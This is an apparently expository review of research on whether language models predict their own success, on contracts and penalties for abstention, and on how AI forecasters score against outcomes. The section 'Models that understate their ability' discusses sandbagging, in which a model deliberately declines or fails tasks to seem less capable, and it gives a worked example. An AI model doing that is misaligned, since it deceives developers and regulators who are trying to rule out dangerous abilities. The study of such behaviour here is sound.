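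Every model's average predicted success rate was still above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only somewhat but declined many more contracts. By the fifth offer, it was accepting about half, and its profit had risen. The profits of other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also grew considerably, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

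These gains came mostly from declining more contracts, since the models became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model's estimates tend to be higher for solvable tasks, but are all so high that it accepts every contract. If it becomes stricter and accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, its average profit rises from zero to 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20 dollars per offer, although its AUROC is unchanged.

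Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions fit the models' own estimates of their chance of success. For each level of profit so far, they looked for a cut-off in these estimates above which a model accepted and below which it declined. The cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. A contractor who cared only about expected money would use a cut-off of 50%, but the models were more cautious. A cut-off of 70% would imply that losing $1 is about 2.3 times (0.7 ÷ 0.3) as bad as gaining $1 is good. The models' instructions to decline any contract they weren't confident about may explain some of this caution.

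The study concludes that the decisions were approximately rational and that the errors were in the estimates. "Rational" here requires only a consistent cut-off and a preference for more money over less, and any cut-off strictly between 0 and 100% is compatible with that preference. The result does show that a model's decisions were closely related to its stated chances of success.

Acceptance therefore revealed a model's stated probability of success. It couldn't have revealed which model was better, because every model could solve exactly half of the tasks. A buyer who hired the models that accepted the most contracts would have picked the most overconfident or least cautious ones, which resemble the overconfident weak vendor in the two-vendor menu. The tasks were also unusually easy to judge, because either all the models could solve a given task or none could. Jobs near the limit of a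 model's ability are probably harder to judge.

### Longer tasks and newer models

The third experiment used 499 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. A model could take up to 70 steps, such as running a command, on each bug, and after every step it estimated its chance of eventual success. Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI and five Claude models. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on bugs they went on to fix, which at first raised their AUROC. Their confidence then slowly rose on the other bugs too, and the AUROC gain disappeared. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the rest.

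The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. Nobody seems to have repeated the contract experiment with later models, but in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected predictions from three slightly newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of each model estimated the chance of success before work began, and another reviewed the finished solution. The last column below shows how a model that accepted every task would have done under Barkan and colleagues' terms.

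| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction after review | AUROC before work | AUROC after review | Average profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | −$0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | −$0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | −$0.46 |

Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, so it would presumably have accepted almost any contract. All three models were slightly better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail before seeing a solution than after, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure of this. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing model's confidence. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the estimates fell about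 equally for correct and incorrect solutions, so they were no more useful to a buyer for telling which solutions would work.

Doubts during the work were no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. But the estimate fell more on tasks it solved than on tasks it failed.

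A single AUROC can also mix two abilities. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates recognising which tasks are hard from recognising which attempts at the same task are going badly. On simulated household tasks, a small open model scored 0.88 on the first and 0.65 on the second, where a rule that only counted the steps taken so far scored 0.75. An agent needs only the first ability if it must accept or decline a contract before starting, but it also needs the second if the contract lets it withdraw halfway through for a smaller penalty.

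### A small contract for every question

A contract can also cover a single question. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found this kind of grading in nine of ten popular benchmarks and argue that it encourages models to make things up. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

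With a 75% threshold, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 in its list of examples, but its formula gives 3.) A model whose answer is right with probability *p* expects *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points from answering:

| Chance of being right | Expected score from answering | Expected score from "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0 |

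Answering has a positive expected value only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The earlier contract that paid a vendor 10 for a success and charged 30 for a failure has the same threshold, because its penalty is also three times its reward.

A model that states a confidence of *c* in effect accepts every contract with a threshold below *c* and declines the others. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that the sum of these contracts, under any non-negative weights, is a proper scoring rule, which means a model cannot raise its expected score by misstating its confidence. If the contract with threshold *t* has weight 2(1 − *t*), the total is one point for a right answer or zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty.

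*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the proposal published in *Nature*, tests four models on 4,326 factual questions. The terms offer partial credit for abstaining, which leads to the same choices as penalizing wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored worse than a model that always says "I don't know". All four improved when they answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The same precaution lowered their accuracy under ordinary grading, so a developer who cared about the usual rankings would have a reason not to use it.

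### Whether models respond to the stated terms

Models responded much less to the penalty in other tests. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, answering improves the expected score only above 99% confidence, but models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash still answered almost every question. The researchers then discarded answers whose stated confidence was below the threshold for that penalty. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of at least 10, this raised the scores of all ten models they list. GPT-5 mini's average, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Still, none of the ten reached the zero they would have scored by never answering, because they stated too much confidence in wrong answers.

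Barkan and colleagues found that decisions were consistent with estimates, which seems to contradict this result, but they never changed the penalty. A model that always used the same cut-off would look consistent in their experiment and insensitive to risk in the other. Wang and colleagues also found that decisions mostly matched stated confidence when the penalty was 5 or less.

A model may abstain often without following the contract's terms. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Moon then told the models the probability that a proposed answer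 was right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Larger and newer models may do better, as those in the *Nature* study did.

The wording of a payoff can matter more than its size. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. About 42% of the answers it gave were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 left this share almost unchanged, while raising the reward for abstaining to 40 cut it to about 29%. A model that maximised its score would then always abstain, but GPT-5 mini still answered about two thirds of the questions it could get right.

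Still, choices may reveal something that stated probabilities do not. In a game from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), a model either answers a question or passes it on, without being asked how confident it is. In most cases, the spread of the model's probabilities over the possible answers was more closely related to its choices than to its stated confidence. The comparison controlled for how difficult the question looked, but the overall difference could be due to chance. An interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, also finds that recent models can act on their confidence, though the results differ between factual and reasoning questions.

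### Rewards in training

A $1 penalty in a prompt takes away no money the model could have spent, so the model's behaviour depends on how it was trained to respond to such text. Zong and colleagues found that multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor barely changed behaviour. An agent that cared only about expected points should behave this way, but a firm would treat a $1 contract very differently from a $1 million one.

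Rewards in training have a more direct effect, because they change the model itself. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common rewards of 1, 0 and −1 fix this threshold at 50%, however hard the questions are. A buyer who wanted a different threshold would need a different model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a model to follow whichever confidence target it is given, and reports fine control over the result.

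Training with penalties can also go wrong. A common method samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score better than the others. Early on, when most answers are wrong, "I don't know" usually scores best. If the model starts giving that response every time, every response scores zero, so there is no better one to reinforce and learning stops. *KARL* (2026) reports this collapse in practice, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives it mathematically.

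Moon instead trained a small model on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon also asked for a reply of a few words, both versions went back to answering about 93% of questions.

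A model has already been trained when a buyer offers it a contract, and the buyer usually doesn't know what rewards were used. Zhang and colleagues warn that a company might train an agent only to maximise the company's profit. If the company collected a fee for every accepted job and never paid for failures, an agent trained this way would learn to accept every job, and the buyer could infer nothing from its acceptance.

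### Losses borne by the vendor

Zhang and colleagues list what an agent can lose in a labour market: the computing power it spends on a job, the other jobs it could have taken, and future income if its reputation suffers. At present these losses fall on the company that runs the agent. A contract that charges the company for failures therefore gives it a reason to correct the model's estimates before accepting a job.

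Suppose the company's records show that the model succeeds on only 60% of the jobs it gives a 90% chance of success. Under a contract with a 75% threshold, the company should program the system to decline those jobs. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical correction almost eliminated the average error in the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made after review. But the correction can't improve AUROC, and the original estimates barely separated successes from failures, so most of the corrected ones would presumably be close to the true success rate of 35%. A system that used them would decline most contracts with equal rewards and penalties, which is what a screening contract is meant to make a weak system do.

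The correction has to be learned from similar work. Moon corrected small models' confidence in their own answers and accepted only answers whose corrected confidence was above a threshold. At a 50% threshold, this scored better than letting the models decide. But when Moon learned the correction from general trivia questions and applied it to a set with many questions about obscure subjects, it scored worse than the models' own decisions at the 75% threshold. A vendor that enters a new field has no records of similar work at first, so its early acceptances are weaker evidence than its later ones.

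When a corrected system accepts a contract, the buyer can infer what the vendor has learned from past results, even if the model has little insight into its own ability. The contract is then with the vendor, which fits the theory better than a model does. If the vendor bears no penalty, the buyer has to rely on the model's own judgement.

### Models that understate their ability

Screening contracts protect a buyer against systems that overstate their abilities. But a model might have a reason to appear weaker than it is, for example if developers or regulators placed tighter restrictions on more capable systems. It could decline jobs it was able to do, and the contracts described here don't penalize a system for declining. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks an ability, which matters to a regulator trying to rule out a dangerous ability.

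Barkan and colleagues note that a model aiming for a particular low score on a test would need to predict which questions it could answer. For example, a model aiming for 50% might expect to be right on 80% of the questions it tries, but actually be right on 60%. It would make a real attempt at 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5% of the questions, fail the rest deliberately, and score 0.625 × 0.6 = 37.5%. Barkan and colleagues expect the shortfall to be large and probably detectable for the models they tested. Better self-prediction would remove this sign of deliberate failure, but it would also make an honest model's acceptance of a contract more informative.

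## How the claims of AI forecasters have fared against outcomes

Forecasting offers a direct check on claims of AI expertise because anyone can score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. This requires waiting, so developers who want a quick answer use back-tests, in which they question a model about past events while trying to hide the results from it. Live tests use questions about unresolved events, so nobody knows the answers yet.

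### Leaked answers in back-tests

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways in which a back-test can give away the answers:

- **The question:** Suppose a tester in 2025 reuses a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026. A model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because otherwise the tester would not have an answer yet.
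- **The search tool:** A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned prominent results about US politics, although the date acquired that association only in 2021.
- **The model's own knowledge:** GPT-4o's stated knowledge ended in October 2023. When the researchers told it that its knowledge ended in November, it described a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents on 15 November. They can't confirm a leak, since the press was discussing such a meeting in October and the model may have guessed the date.

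Even a few leaked answers matter when forecasters have similar scores. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a back-test in which an AI system had an average Brier penalty of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A forecaster could close that gap just by knowing the answers to 3% of the questions. Paleka and colleagues found that a model could deduce leaked answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one older back-test and at least 10% in another.

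In 2024, Phan and three other researchers published a back-test titled *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, which drew public objections. Their system discarded search results that were obviously from after the forecast date, but Paleka and colleagues point out that such a filter misses some leaks. Danny Halawi questioned the supposed cutoff date of GPT-4o's knowledge, and Bosse and colleagues published a rebuttal of this and similar papers. Paleka and colleagues argue that such results are hard to trust, but do not claim to have proved that leaks produced the good scores.

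Later back-tests are more careful. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) used four safeguards, including a second model that screened search results for later information. An audit still flagged 1.5% of the results that got through.

### Winning by gambling

A good score on a sound test may also fail to carry over to new questions. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. Each event has a 90% chance under one party and a 10% chance under the other. An honest forecaster answers 50% every time and has a penalty of 0.25. A forecaster that gambles assumes a particular party will win and answers 90% or 10% accordingly. Its expected penalty is 0.09 if that party wins and 0.73 if it loses, or 0.41 on average.

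The gambler is the worse forecaster, but has an even chance of beating the honest one by a wide margin. If many models with different assumptions compete, the top-ranked one is probably a lucky gambler. Human contestants already gamble to win. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who structured the answers "to maximize my probability of winning". They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the ranking.

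### Checks before the outcome is known

Some forecasting errors can be found before the outcome is known. If a model puts the chance of a recession by June at 30% and by December at 25%, at least one figure is wrong, since a recession by June is also a recession by December. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) builds a test from such contradictions. It asks a model sets of logically related questions and measures each contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it. For example, a model might give each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election. A trader could sell the model a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

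Consistency checks can catch careless reasoning and answers that change with the wording of a question. A buyer can apply them to forecasts about 2040 without waiting for the outcomes. In the 2024 tests, more consistent models also tended to have lower Brier penalties.

However, a consistent forecaster may know nothing. A program that treats each day's rain as a fair coin toss gives a 25% chance to two rainy days in a row and 75% to at least one dry day, and never contradicts itself. The complete theories in Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem are all consistent, including those that an uninformed expert picks at random. The gambler that assumes an election result would also pass the consistency checks if it applied the assumption to every question. Consistency could also become less closely linked to accuracy if developers trained models to pass the checks.

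### ForecastBench and the price of copying

ForecastBench, a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has 500 questions in each round. Half are generated from databases, such as the question of whether a share price will rise. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and include the crowd's probability (the "market price") from ten days before the forecasts are due. A system must answer at least 95% of the questions to be ranked, so it can't pick only the easy ones, but entrants risk little more than their reputation.

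The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who answered one round in July 2024. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from them. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had also become the first system with known developers to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. A test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with either being more accurate.

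Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, rarely updated their forecasts and have not answered new questions since 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

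Good Judgment's other objection is that the systems may be copying. The forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates what copying would earn. ForecastBench converts the average Brier penalty into an index, 100 × (1 − √penalty), which is 100 for a perfect forecaster. In August 2026, the scores on market questions were:

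| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the market price | 68.1 |
| Copies the supplied price | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Nearly all of the baseline models' skill came from the supplied price, and they would have scored higher by copying it unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than a forecaster that copied the price.

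Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the newer price from the due date. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the price. Dominus argues that these two should be considered separately because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is weaker for Cassi, since the Institute singled it out for its high rank on the same leaderboard.

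For market questions, ForecastBench in effect compares each forecaster's Brier penalty with the market's, and Barreras and Riascos's contract pays the same difference. Ignorance is harder to hide in this comparison than in a calibration test. An uninformed forecaster can become calibrated by randomising, but it would then do worse than any market whose prices distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. It can avoid doing much worse only by copying the market's prices, so the evidence of expertise is how far a forecaster beats the market. The average penalty for Cassi's system was 0.022 below the market's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0055 to 0.040.

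Comparing index scores from different dates can be misleading. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters a score of 80.3 on market questions in April 2026, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their margin over the market had not changed. The score fell because the scale depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, which had become harder.

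### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems, or bots, with people who answer the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the choice. It then combined those bots' forecasts and compared the result with the professionals' forecasts.

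A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest figure and the earlier ones:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
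| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant. The best individual forecasters were still human, but their lead shrank. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

Bot makers competed for $50,000 in the spring and owed nothing for bad forecasts, so they had the same reason to gamble as the contestant in 2022. They could also skip questions. Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores relative to other participants, so a bot gains by answering only the questions on which it expects to beat the average. A bot called futuresearch had one of the five highest average scores but answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. Its high average could be due to luck or to choosing questions that suited it.

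In another Metaculus tournament, the Metaculus Cup, a bot was in first place on 20 August with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621 (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). These were interim standings, and de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The summer results, which Metaculus published two weeks later, better support the claim that AI forecasters equal top humans than the claim that they beat them.

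### Trading with real money

In a prediction market, a trader can buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. At a price of 20 cents, the contract is worth buying only if the event's chance is above 20%, so each offer resembles the threshold contracts that researchers give language models. A trader who has no information beyond what the price reflects should decline every offer, because fees and the gap between buying and selling prices make the average trade lose money.

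*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days from 12 January 2026. The models chose from a fixed list of 29 series of markets and could decline any trade. For the last four weeks they also traded on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange.

| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return |
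|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 95 | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% | 18 | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 127 | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 86 | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 155 | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 0 | 0.0% |

Every model lost money on Kalshi, and the model that did best on Polymarket was the one that declined to trade. The instructions told the models to trade only when they expected a profit, so they seem to have overestimated their advantage over the market, much as the models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment overestimated their chances of solving a task. Their losses also reflect poor timing and badly sized bets, so the returns don't measure forecasting alone. The models traded real money that wasn't their own, and losing it affected them only by limiting their further trades. Newer models have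 since replaced all six.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four models to forecast all 104 matches before they took place. None had a lower Brier penalty, a measure of forecast error, than the betting market. The models' betting returns ranged from −18% to +10%, but luck alone would typically move the return on 104 equal bets at even odds by about 10 percentage points. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 10% profit even though the market forecast the matches better.

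The four models also picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so they differed in only about eight. This supports the suspicion that rival language models are poor substitutes for independent experts.

### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasters learn within days how accurate they were, and each storm brings a new series of forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and Google DeepMind's model was among the most accurate at predicting storms' paths that season.

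A good record on such forecasts is strong evidence of expertise, because the model's rivals include specialists who can consult its forecasts as well as those of other models. Developers don't choose which storms occur, so they have little room to favour easy questions, and a storm's position is less open to dispute than whether a customer's problem was resolved. But a season contains few storms, and errors in successive forecasts of the same storm tend to be correlated, so the size of any lead is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent forecasts. The model can also learn from past storms, whereas a forecaster of an unprecedented event has no past cases to learn from.

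### Distant, conditional and rare events

Most live tests cover only the next few days or months. Superforecasters answered 90 market questions for ForecastBench in July 2024, and two years later Dominus could score only 57 of them. A buyer who wants advice about the next decade has almost no track record to check.

Many decisions depend on conditional forecasts, such as how a new law would affect crime. If the law doesn't pass, nobody can score the forecast. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. That would show whether a system can predict the effects of decisions in the game, though skill there may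 not carry over to real policies.

AI forecasters have also done poorly at predicting progress in AI. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a small set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. A single miss is weak evidence, but Alexander describes years of similar underestimates. Forecasts about AI also tend to depend on the overall pace of progress, so forecasters who misjudge that pace will be wrong on many questions at once.

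Average scores are also a poor measure of skill with rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half of the questions concern events with a 50% chance of happening and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who perfectly predicts whether each rare event will happen, but says 50% on the other questions, has an average penalty of 0.125. Another forecaster says 5% for every rare event but has some skill on the other questions, where its penalty is 0.15 instead of 0.25. Its average is about 0.099, so it ranks higher, although a buyer who wanted warnings of rare disasters should hire the first.
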